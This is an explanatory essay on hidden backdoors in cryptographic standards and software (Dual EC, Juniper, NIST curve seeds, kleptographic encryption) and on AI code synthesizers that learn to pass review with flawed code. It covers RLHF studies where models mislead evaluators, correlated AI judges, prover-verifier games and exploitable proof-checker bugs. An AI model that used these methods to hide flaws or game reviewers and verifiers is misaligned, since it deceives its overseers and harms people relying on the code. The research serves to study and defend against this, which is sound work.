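Reviewers noticed the unexplained constant Q early. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) reprints an email exchange from October 2004 in which John Kelsey, who was drafting the standard at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked where Q came from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a workshop, replied that it was in essence "the public key for some random private key". He added that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, had rejected a more transparent way of generating Q and had forbidden him to discuss it publicly.

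Two researchers at Certicom had worked out the attack by January 2005, and the company applied for patents on it. According to *Dual EC DRBG*, a web page about those patents, the NSA knew of the backdoor by 2005. The application became public in July 2006, a month after NIST issued the standard. NIST let users generate their own points but recommended against it, and products had to use the published points to get government certification.

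In September 2013, the *New York Times* reported that classified NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default generator in RSA's software library. NIST (2013) told users to stop using the algorithm, and NIST (2014) removed it from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence.

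Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said in 2014 that the agency wanted the algorithm in the standard for its own use and was happy to let others choose different parameters. Bernstein and colleagues point out that the NSA has not explained the certification rule or its instruction to Johnson. The evidence that the NSA kept *d* is strong but circumstantial, because nobody has published *d*.

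The backdoor would have been practical to use. Bernstein, Lange, Niederhagen and others replaced the points in several widely used libraries with their own and attacked the encrypted connections that websites use. With 16 processors, the attack took at most about two seconds for one version of RSA's library and about an hour for another.

Readers of Dual EC identified the danger before the standard came out, and outside cryptographers also showed that its output was slightly biased. The backdoor remained in products because NIST and software companies did not act on these findings. Dual EC was also thousands of times slower than its alternatives, so a more carefully designed algorithm might have attracted less criticism.

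### The constant that intruders replaced at Juniper

Juniper Networks used Dual EC with its own Q in ScreenOS, the operating system of its firewalls. In 2012, an intruder changed that Q in the source code, along with the expected result of a self-test. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues found in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* that the new output was indistinguishable from the old. Juniper distributed the altered versions until December 2015, when it discovered the change in an internal code review. It initially fixed this by restoring the old Q, whose origin it has never explained.

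The second generator in ScreenOS never ran, although Juniper had said that it processed Dual EC's output and so made Dual EC harmless. Its loop used a counter that another function had already set to its final value, so the program returned raw Dual EC output. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in that routine read it and missed this one. The laboratory that certified the product missed it too. As far as Checkoway and colleagues know, Juniper's own engineers wrote that code in 2008, and there is no public evidence that they meant to weaken it. It was easier to find an innocent explanation for the code, as for the best entries in the underhanded contests, than for the constant.

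### Constants above suspicion

Designers can try to avoid such doubts by using "nothing-up-my-sleeve numbers", which are constants that they clearly did not choose freely. One method is to take the digits of a famous number, as the Brainpool group did in 2005 when it derived its elliptic curves from π and *e*. Another is to publish a seed and calculate the constant from it with a hash function, since nobody knows how to work backwards from a desired constant to a seed.

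Neither method removes all choice. A designer can try seeds until the result has a property that only they know about. With famous numbers, the designer can still choose the number, the hash function, the byte encoding of the digits and the rules for rejecting a curve. With 16 famous numbers, 8 hash functions, 16 encodings and 32 sets of rules, there are 65,536 combinations, and the designer needs to publish only one. If a secret weakness affects one curve in 65,536, the designer can expect to find about one weak curve that has a respectable explanation.

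*How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) describes the choice of a curve as a protocol between two users and an authority called Jerry, who may pick any curve that passes the public's test of acceptability. Its estimates of how much work sabotage takes therefore depend on what the public can be persuaded to accept. Users can take little assurance from a number that looks natural unless they know how many equally natural alternatives its maker could have chosen.

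### The seeds of the US elliptic curves

The name Jerry refers to Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee who generated the seeds for the US standard curves. NIST published these curves in 2000, and they protect much of the web. Each seed is a 160-bit number, and the standard derives one of the curve's coefficients from its hash. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation. Solinas was said to have recalled hashing a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". In 2019, Steve Weis, a security engineer, filed a request titled *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*, but NIST had no record of the method.

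In October 2026, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke, and the model solved it in under half an hour. The seeds came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that Solinas's program had started from the computer's clock. The program took 20 bytes at a time and tried them as a seed until it found a valid curve.

Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, wrote his own version of the procedure and reproduced the seeds. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) lists the clock readings. The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, was the 1,842nd candidate in a run that started on August 16, 1997, at 01:52:34 UTC. The procedure finds about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody has explained why the agency skipped the others.

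The discovery greatly reduces the number of seeds the NSA could have chosen. Even if the agency could use any second in 1997 and 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable candidates, it had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. A hypothetical attack that Bernstein and Lange had described needed 70 bits, so Valsorda considers that attack ruled out. A billion options would still be enough to find a weakness that affects one curve in a million, but cryptanalysts have studied these curves for more than 25 years without finding one. The discovery does not explain the Q in Dual EC, for which the designer could have used any of about 2^256 points.

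### Why hiding needs honest variation

The curve seeds and Q suggest that, in general, a maker can hide something in an object only to the extent that honestly made versions of it differ. Cryptographers have proved forms of this principle for encrypted messages.

*Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) studies an attacker who replaces a user's encryption program with one that leaks the user's key. The messages must still decrypt normally, or the user would notice. Many encryption methods start each message with a random number, often 128 bits long, that anyone can see. The altered program can replace this number with the user's key, encrypted with a key of the attacker's so that it looks random to everyone else.

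Bellare and colleagues also describe an attack that works on almost any randomized encryption method. In a simple version, the program encrypts the message with new random numbers until a secret function of the result equals the next bit of the user's key. Each message takes two attempts on average and leaks one bit, so 128 messages leak a 128-bit key. They prove that nobody without the attacker's key can efficiently detect their attack, even with the user's key.

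An encryption method resists such attacks if, for every key, message and position in the sequence, exactly one encrypted text decrypts correctly. An altered program whose output always decrypts correctly must then produce the same output as the unaltered program, so it leaks nothing. This guarantee is also a theorem, and it holds even for users who have never seen the program's source code.

The theorem covers only the encrypted text, and Bellare and colleagues note that a program could still leak the key through the timing of its messages. The theorem also assumes that the program always behaves correctly. An altered program could behave correctly except on one trigger message, when it would send the key instead of the proper text. Routine tests would almost certainly miss that message. *Subverting Decryption in AEAD*, by Armour and Poettering, describes another attack, which alters the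 program that decrypts messages instead of the one that encrypts them.

Steganography, the study of hiding messages in innocent-looking ones, provides a more general result. In 2002, Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn proved that if one-way functions exist, people who share a key can hide messages in any kind of communication that they can imitate and that is sufficiently unpredictable. If disguised objects have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, hiding *k* bits requires at least 2^*k* different honest objects, because each possible message needs its own object.

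Fooling an efficient test requires less true variation among honest objects, because they only have to look varied to the inspector. The curve seeds looked like arbitrary 160-bit numbers for 26 years, although the process that produced them allowed only about a billion possible seeds. An inspector who learns how honest makers work can therefore reduce the room for hiding without changing the object.

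### How much room weights and programs leave

The table compares the freedom of honest makers in several cases. The figures for the two loan programs are assumptions chosen for illustration:

| Object | What an honest maker can vary | Approximate room |
|---|---|---|
| Five-line loan program | Ten two-way choices of names and layout | 10 bits |
| Seed of a US standard curve | Clock reading and candidate | 30 bits |
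| Q in Dual EC | Any point on the curve | 256 bits |
| A million initial weights | Each an independent random number | 25 million bits |
| The same weights from a known generator | A 64-bit seed | 64 bits |
| Large synthesized loan program | The last three digits of 5,000 tuned thresholds | 50,000 bits |

The short loan program has no room for a 256-bit verification key, because the bank's rule sets its income limit and multiplier, and a tool can standardize its names and layout. But this only prevents backdoors that even a perfect reader couldn't detect. Åkesson's warhead detector needed no randomness, because it relied on a mistake that real readers make.

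A network's initial weights offer far more room, though less than it seems if they come from a short seed. The Fourier backdoor requires a trainer who can supply the random directions themselves. A trainer who had to generate them from a 64-bit seed with a standard generator would almost certainly fail, even after trying every seed with every plausible backdoor key. For a given key, a random direction has about a 10 percent chance that its inner product with the key is within 0.05 of a half-integer, so the chance that all 1,200 directions in a network of the size that Collins and colleagues tested would qualify is about 10^−1,200.

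The Fourier result also applies to some readable programs. Anyone can write its classifier as a short loop that computes cosines, plus a table of random directions. With 1,200 directions of 64 numbers each, the table has 76,800 entries. An inspector of this program sees the same numbers as an inspector of the network, so the proof of undetectability also applies to the program, under the same assumptions and at the same sizes. The proof requires honest versions of the program to contain such a table, and the key is no more useful than it was in the network.

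We can only infer whether the result extends to large synthesized programs. A synthesizer that tunes its programs on data would probably fill them with thresholds and learned tables. In the illustration, the thresholds alone could hold almost 200 verification keys. But a hidden number gives someone power only if the program uses it in the right way, and readers can inspect the code that does so. The honest algorithms in Dual EC and the Fourier classifier already used their constants in this way. A program that only compares a threshold once with an applicant's income does not use it that way, and nobody has shown how to build an undetectable backdoor from ordinary thresholds alone.

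Learned tables are a more serious concern. If part of a program multiplies its inputs by a table of numbers and adds up the results, that part is a layer of a neural network, whatever language the program is written in. Constructions for backdooring networks might then work there, but proving the backdoor undetectable would require a reference distribution for honest synthesized programs, and nobody has one. A reviewer who asks why a table contains 0.8137 may learn only that this value worked best on the data, which is also the explanation for a network's weights.

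## What happens when a synthesizer is optimized to pass review

A synthesizer that tunes a program on data keeps a constant such as 0.8137 because that value scored best. If reviewers decide which programs survive, it can similarly keep a flaw, because a flaw they overlook does not lower the program's score. Misleading code can therefore accumulate without anyone intending to deceive.

Suppose a synthesizer submits loan programs to a bank until the bank's reviewers accept one. The reviewers approve 90 percent of correct programs and only 5 percent of flawed ones, a far better record than developers had in the studies of code review. How much the bank can trust an approved program still depends on how often the synthesizer gets the task right:

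| Submitted programs that are correct | Approved programs that are flawed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 85% |

The reviewers are equally careful in every row, but on the hardest tasks nearly everything they review is wrong, so most of what they approve is wrong too.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found a similar pattern when reviewers were replaced by unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the results. Language models kept writing solutions until one passed. They solved the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts went to harder tasks, where a passing program was more likely to be wrong. Once the researchers counted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, further attempts soon did more harm than good. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) assumes such errors occur and works out how to divide computing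 time between producing candidates and checking them.

### The odds over many attempts

If a synthesizer submits 100 variants of a flawed program, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of passing review, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4 percent.

Requiring approval from several reviewers helps a great deal if they make independent mistakes. The table's middle column assumes that they do. In the last column, each reviewer still misses 5 percent of flawed variants overall, but one variant in 100 has a kind of flaw that none of them can see:

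| Reviewers who must all approve | Chance that a flawed variant passes, independent mistakes | Chance with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 22.1% | 68.9% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 63.6% |
| 10 | about 1 in 100 billion | 63.4% |

With the shared blind spot, the last seven reviewers achieve almost nothing.

Even independent reviewers only raise the number of attempts a synthesizer needs. With three reviewers, about 41,000 variants would bring the chance that at least one passes all three back to 99.4 percent. No team of people would read that many versions of one program, but developers commonly train language models against an automated substitute for human judgment, which can score as many versions as the developers want.

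Training also differs from a single search because it repeats the selection and builds on the results. Suppose reviewers approve 90 percent of correct programs and 95 percent of programs with a certain hidden flaw, perhaps because the correct version needs an awkward special case that reviewers tend to question. Suppose also that each round of training changes how common each kind of program is in proportion to its approval rate. If the flaw starts in one program in 1,000, it is in fewer than 2 percent after 50 rounds, 18 percent after 100 and 77 percent after 150. It spreads because it makes the code look better to reviewers. If they merely missed it and approved both kinds equally often, it would stay at one in 1,000.

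### Reviewers with the same blind spots

AI reviewers often share blind spots. In the *CyberDual* study, all three reviewing models missed the same attack about seven times as often as they would have if their mistakes were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem for text. Nine language models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If the errors of two judges have an average correlation of φ, a panel of *k* judges is worth

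*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. With the measured φ of 0.39, the nine judges were worth 2.2. However many similar judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The same measure gave 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators across three collections of questions, so people's mistakes overlapped too, but less.

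Mixing models from different companies only partly reduces the judges' shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, while pairs of different models averaged 0.24.

These figures come from judgments about text, where the right answer is sometimes debatable. Code reviewers can run the code, and two reviewers who run different tests should make less similar mistakes. The figures therefore do not apply directly to code, though *CyberDual* found the same tendency there.

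### Training a model on what people accept

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training language models, rewards a model for answers that people approve. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this training also makes wrong answers more convincing. In a pilot study, their evaluators mostly judged a program by running two or three simple tests. As a stand-in for human approval of programs, the researchers therefore rewarded a small coding model whenever its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. The correlation between this measure and people's verdicts was 0.59, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one person's verdicts and another's.

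Ten students with Python experience then judged programs the model had written for 250 problems before and after this training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. A program counted as correct only if it passed the full set of tests, 34 on average.

After the model's training, the share of programs that students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, but the programs were hardly more often correct. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong programs that students accepted rose from 29.6 to 47.9 percent. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent, even though they spent slightly longer on the later programs and tried more varied tests.

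Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test that a student wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the student's tests. They also had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so the students could not easily follow the logic and had to rely on their tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27 percent of the full test set, compared with 58 percent for the program from before training. The earlier program was divided into separate, readable parts, so its error was easy to find.

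When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the full test set instead, its wrong programs misled people far less often, and more of its programs were correct. They also tried a detector that reads a network's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, but it did little better than chance on their own model.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the original study. The training software cut off the end of 30 to 35 percent of the programming problems. It also limited programs to 384 tokens (words or pieces of words), which alone might have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

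The faults were worse in the other half of the study, where a model answered questions about a story. The software shortened the stories so much that 86 to 88 percent of the questions had no answer in the remaining text, and the model that assigned the rewards received none of the story. After Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent, whereas the original study had found no improvement. They did not repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model. They accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but think the original study exaggerates the effect.

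The criticism makes the measured increase in accepted programs an unreliable estimate for a well-run system. It also fits the selection argument, because a model given only part of a problem can rarely solve it and so earns reward mainly by producing programs that look right. A well-run synthesizer would be in the same position on tasks beyond its ability. The result with the full test set also suggests that the shortened problems were not the whole cause, assuming Wen and colleagues kept the same limits in that run.

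### Training for solutions that a weaker checker can follow

Developers can also reward a model for output that is easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using school math problems with known answers. They first trained a model only to get the answers right. Its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution got worse at judging them.

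Kirchner and colleagues then had two models play a game in rounds:

1. They trained a small "verifier" to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.
2. They trained a far larger "prover" in two roles. In the helpful role it earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the sneaky role for wrong solutions that did so.
3. They added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training examples and started the next round.

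The sneaky prover needed more training in each round to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. In the main test, 75 people made almost 16,000 judgments of solutions from the helpful prover and from models without this training. Over the rounds, they became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these were as easy to judge as the original model's, and many more of them were correct.

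The evidence on deliberately misleading solutions is weaker. Ten people judged these solutions, and the judges' accuracy fell from round to round. But they saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. Kirchner and colleagues call this test potentially flawed.

In another version of the game, the researchers rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether or not the solution was correct. In early rounds, this training eventually pushed the prover's accuracy below 20 percent, as the selection argument would lead us to expect when the checker is weak. Verifiers that had learned from earlier failures generally took longer to fool. However, the researchers found no clear sign that this version made solutions easier for people to judge.

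Training for legibility lowered accuracy. The model trained to be checkable solved about 60 percent of the problems, compared with 80 percent for the model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, nearly eliminated this loss by using two models. One solved the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrote the solution so that a small verifier could check it, while keeping the same answer. With smaller models than Kirchner's, the solver got 57.0 percent right and the translator 56.9 percent, compared with 22.3 percent for a single model trained in the older way. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge.

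A synthesizer could divide the work the same way, with one system searching for a working program and another rewriting it for readers. But confirming that two programs behave alike on every input is much harder than confirming that two math solutions give the same number. If nobody can confirm it, reviewers may approve a readable program that behaves differently from the original. Even a faithful rewrite keeps the original's mistakes, though it may make them easier to see.

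### More changes than people read

Reviewers can catch problems only in the code they look at. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes each completed. Ten months later, the developers had reached the target, and the company labeled about 90 percent of changes as written by AI.

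The total number of changes had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. Automated review filled the gap:

| Share of changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that roughly nine times as many changes went through with no human review.

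Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same repository. When people did review AI-written code, they commented slightly more than on other code and took about 20 percent longer to approve it, so they were not simply approving it without scrutiny. But developers reverse only changes they know are bad. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects, which are the kind that selection for approval would leave behind. They also studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI, so other firms may have changed less.

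### Constraints that apply at any size

Readable code still makes deception difficult for a writer with a particular goal, because the code must both look right and do one specific wrong thing, the two constraints Wheeler described. Readability therefore protects a bank well against someone who wants one particular loan approved, but less well against a synthesizer selected for passing review, because any wrong behavior that reviewers miss will survive.

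Untargeted flaws are usually less dangerous because nobody is waiting to exploit them. But a second reward can favor flaws that have a particular effect. If the bank also rewards the synthesizer for profitable programs, a mistake that overcharges borrowers increases its total reward, as long as reviewers miss it.

Extra checks only increase the number of candidates an automatic search has to try. Wheeler's five checks caught three quarters of the contest programs, so a synthesizer facing equally effective checks would need about four times as many candidates. It could run public checks itself before submitting anything. Wheeler recommends keeping the details of some checks private. This would work against a synthesizer too, but only if the results never influence its training. If the developers adjust the synthesizer each time it fails a private check, they will gradually select for programs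 that pass that check too.

A synthesizer can also learn what reviewers tend to look for. The wrong programs in Wen's study passed tests that the students wrote only after training had ended, and a more capable model might infer a reviewer's habits from far less evidence. Those programs were short, so keeping programs small does not prevent this. Choosing a reviewer that differs from the synthesizer may help. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can predict a verifier's mistakes more easily when the two models are similar, which is a reason not to let a model review its own code.

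### What changes as programs grow

A preference for short programs should eliminate many planted triggers. The line that approves any amount ending in 4271 makes the loan program longer without improving its results on ordinary applications, so a synthesizer with this preference would normally omit it. A penalty for complexity would also have disfavored some of the tangled programs in Wen's study.

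However, many underhanded programs are shorter than the honest versions. Åkesson left out a line, Blackburn left out a comma, and "<" is one character shorter than "<=". Preferring shorter programs removes unnecessary additions, but it also favors leaving out any safeguard that the tests never use. For example, if nobody in the test data earns less than $20,000, the shortest loan program with a perfect score has no minimum income.

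Brevity is also harder to enforce in large programs, because no general method can find the shortest program for a task. A synthesizer that came within 10 percent of the shortest length would leave about 10 unnecessary lines in a 100-line program and about 10,000 in a 100,000-line program, which is plenty of room for a hidden branch.

Another argument for code is that the evidence stays in the text. A better reviewer may find a flaw next year that every reviewer misses today. GPT-6-Sol, for example, caught most of the attacks that Sonnet 5 had missed. Once someone understands a flaw, they can search the whole program for others like it, which is most useful when the program is large. But the flaw can do harm before anyone finds it. Juniper's customers used firewalls with the altered constant for about three years. Someone also has to pay for the second review, and at the company that He and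 colleagues studied, no person had reviewed about a third of the changes even once.

Large programs also give a writer more ways to spread a flaw across modules. Small programs can hide such flaws too, since Åkesson needed only three files, but three files make only three pairs for a reviewer to compare. A thousand files make 499,500 pairs, and some flaws may involve three or more files. A language with strict rules about how modules exchange data lets the compiler do some of this checking, and would have stopped Åkesson's trick. But the compiler would not detect that one module of the loan program supplies yearly income while another expects monthly income, if both are plain numbers.

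The volume of code is the most serious problem for human review. In April 2026, the developers in He's study produced an average of 44 changes each, and the median change was 61 lines long. That is about 2,700 lines per developer per month. At the 12 minutes per line that the Pvote reviewers spent, reading those lines would take about 540 hours, so each developer would need more than three full-time reviewers. A limit on program size would make thorough reading possible again, but only for tasks that a short program can do well.

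## Safeguards that do not depend on finding the planted behavior

Few companies would hire three full-time reviewers for every developer, but some safeguards work even if nobody finds the planted behavior. They exclude it in advance or limit what it can affect.

### Proof-carrying code

In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed that whoever supplies a program should also supply a proof that it is safe. The user writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must and must not do. The supplier, whom nobody needs to trust, delivers the program with a proof in a formal language. A small checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the conclusion is that this exact program meets the specification.

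Checking a proof is mechanical, even when finding one is very hard. Necula and Lee attached proofs to packet filters, small programs that select network messages inside an operating system. Checking a proof took one to three milliseconds, and the filter then ran at full speed. Rice's theorem does not rule this out, because the checker rejects any program that comes without a valid proof. The user still has to trust the checker and the specification.

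### A sorting routine that leaks

Suppose the bank orders a routine that sorts a list of incomes, and writes this specification:

- Each number in the output is at least as large as the one before it.
- The output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

The second condition is essential, because a routine that always returned an empty list would meet the first. A supplier delivers the following program with a valid proof:

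```
sort(list):
    for i from 2 to length(list):
        j = i
        while j > 1 and list[j-1] > list[j]:
            swap list[j-1] and list[j]
            j = j - 1
    repeat list[1] times: do nothing
    return list
```

The short proof shows that the first *i* numbers are in order after each round of the outer loop, and that swapping never adds or removes a number. The "do nothing" line does not change the list, so the proof holds with or without it. But that line makes the running time grow with the lowest income, so anyone who can time the routine can work out that income.

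Deleting the line does not stop every leak. The rest of the routine makes one swap for each pair of numbers in the wrong order, so it makes none for 10, 20, 30, 40 and six for 40, 30, 20, 10. If an outsider can have a number of their own sorted together with one applicant's income, they can work out from the running time which is larger. By halving the range each time, they can find any income below a million dollars in 20 runs.

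The bank therefore adds a third condition that, for any two lists of the same length, the routine must take the same number of steps and access the same memory locations in the same order. Showing a violation requires comparing two runs. The supplier's routine violates this condition, so the supplier cannot prove that the routine meets it.

A sorting routine that always makes the same comparisons can pass. One for four numbers compares positions 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 1 and 3, 2 and 4, and finally 2 and 3, swapping the two numbers whenever the larger comes first. The first comparison turns 40, 10, 30, 20 into 10, 40, 30, 20, and the second turns that into 10, 40, 20, 30. The third changes nothing, the fourth produces 10, 30, 20, 40, and the last produces 10, 20, 30, 40. By a standard theorem, such a routine sorts every list of four numbers if it sorts the 16 lists made of zeros and ones, so a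 short calculation can prove it correct.

Even this proof covers only the number of steps the code takes, not how long they take to run. In 2022 researchers described an attack called Hertzbleed, which exploits processors that change their clock speed depending on the data they handle. The researchers recovered a secret key from code written to take the same number of steps for every key.

### Restricted languages and limited access

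A restricted language gives every program certain properties without a separate proof. In Rust, for example, code that does not use the "unsafe" keyword normally cannot read or write outside the memory it is allowed to use. All the attacks in the *CyberDual* study were memory errors, so a rule against unsafe code would have turned most of them into controlled crashes, even if reviewers had missed them. Wuffs, a Google language for decoding files, is stricter. Its programs cannot open files or contact a network, and its compiler rejects any program in which it cannot establish that every calculation stays in range.

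An operating system can also limit a component by running it in a separate process that may only read its input and return its output, which is all a compression library needs to do. If the backdoored xz library had been confined this way, it could not have intercepted SSH's login check, though it could still have altered the data it unpacked.

Limits on access do nothing about wrong answers, such as the false "yes" from Åkesson's warhead detector.

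### Rewriting from the specification

One protection against wrong answers is to have someone else rewrite the program from the specification without seeing the first version. The second writer has no reason to approve loan requests because they end in 4271, since the bank's rule does not mention that number. The bank can discard the original, or run both programs and stop whenever they disagree. If it runs both, the first applicant to use the trigger for a loan that the rule forbids will expose it.

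Programmers working independently make some of the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs written separately from one specification. In a million tests, multiple programs failed on the same test far more often than independent errors would explain. A planted trigger is less likely than an honest mistake to appear in two versions, unless their makers are working together or the same language model wrote both.

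A rewrite also copies any flaws in the specification. Anyone who faithfully rewrote Dual EC from the US standard would have reproduced its possible backdoor, because the standard prescribed the constant Q.

### How well AI systems write verified code

For a long time, proofs took too much work to be practical for most software. The 2009 verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel took about 20 person-years of work on proofs for some 8,700 lines of C. Language models are now reducing the work required.

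*A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) tested whether models can write a program and its proof from only a formal specification, using a collection of 12,504 specifications. Models solved 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verification tool for Rust), and 27 percent in Lean. Dafny leaves most proof steps to an automatic solver, while in Lean the writer usually has to construct more of the proof. On the simpler task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the best result rose from 68 to 96 percent in about a year.

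Results also depend on the choice of tasks. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives identical specifications for 77 classical algorithms in all three languages, and Gemini-3 Flash solved 40.3 percent of the tasks in Dafny.

Results were worse when the model also had to write the specification. *VERINA* (2025) scores code, specifications and proofs separately. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of *VERINA*'s 189 tasks and correct specifications for 52.3 percent, but completed only 4.9 percent of the proofs. One reason for the gap is that *VERINA* requires a finished program before the proof begins, while the vericoding benchmark lets a model change its program to make the proof easier.

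The low scores for proofs are out of date. By September 2026 Anthropic had announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. A system that can produce such a proof is unlikely to have difficulty proving a sorting routine correct.

Specifications are a more lasting problem, because a weak one makes the proof easy and worthless. *Automating Formal Verification* cites earlier work showing that models can score well on verified-code benchmarks by exploiting specifications that require too little. For *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore selected 161 problems by hand to exclude specifications that an empty answer would satisfy. They also required each model-written specification to match a hidden reference version.

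A bank that orders a new program has no hidden reference. If the untrusted writer also supplies the specification, the writer can leave out the condition that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, and a routine that returns an empty list will pass. Someone at the bank therefore has to read the specification, which could be as underhanded as any source code. Reading it instead of the program saves a lot of work when it is much shorter, as it usually is for a compression library, but saves none for the loan rule, whose five lines are already about as short as a specification could be.

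### Bugs in the checker and around it

Parts of a system that a proof does not cover can also fail. AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. Testers then used Claude to run it on altered inputs. sambowne and Spindler (2026), in *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27*, report that 105 million runs found two bugs, both outside the verified code. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* identifies one as a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the support code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The developers of Lean (2026) fixed an overflow of this kind in April. A flaw in the runtime can be as useful to an attacker as one in the verified code.

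Bugs in the checker are more serious because they undermine every proof. Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, to check proofs. On July 22, 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel bug Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program running alongside the kernel could use the bug to make it accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from writers who may be dishonest.

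Six days later, Lean (2026) fixed another kernel bug, discovered by Ramana Kumar, that could be exploited even against comparator. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this bug, but Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. A second checker therefore helps less against a writer who studies both checkers than against accidental errors.

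In September the security company Trail of Bits described another bug in Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a tiny bogus proof of the theorem as checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

A synthesizer that earns rewards for accepted proofs could find such bugs by trial and error, just as it could find a reviewer's blind spots. But proof checkers have an important advantage over human reviewers. Once developers fix a bug, users can run the repaired checker on every old proof with little effort, and any proof that relied on the bug will fail.

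### Averaging over noisy inputs

Proofs are much harder to use for neural networks, because nobody can write a precise specification for a task like recognizing a cat. Bhattacharjee and colleagues could prove their tax network accurate because the tax schedule already existed as a formula. Choudhary and colleagues conclude from their attack on image classifiers that research should focus on neutralizing backdoors without identifying them.

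The simplest way to try this is to add random noise to an input many times and average the answers. Suppose the loan program that approves any amount ending in 4271 receives a request for $154,271 from an applicant whose limit is $140,000. If the bank adds a random whole number between −500 and 500 to the amount, only one of the 1,001 possible results ends in 4271. The program will refuse almost all the altered requests, so the bank refuses the loan. This method is less accurate near the limit. For a request of $139,990, the program would approve only about half of the altered requests, so the bank could wrongly refuse the loan.

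Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that averaging a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of an input makes the result nearly constant under changes to the input that are much smaller than the noise. This holds for any classifier, even one that a malicious trainer built. It needs only a fixed number of queries per input. The averaged classifier stays about as accurate as the original, provided that the true answers vary smoothly and the noise is not too large.

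This protection fails if the trigger can be larger than the noise. An attacker who knows the noise level can plant a program that approves every applicant with an income within $2,000 of $17,000, a debt within $2,000 of $83,000 and a request within $2,000 of $412,000. Very few honest applicants fall within all three ranges, so accuracy tests will probably miss the backdoor. An application near the middle of each range stays inside it after noise of up to $500, so every vote will be a yes. Goldwasser and colleagues add that error-correcting codes, which let a message survive some damage, can make their signature backdoor withstand noise too.

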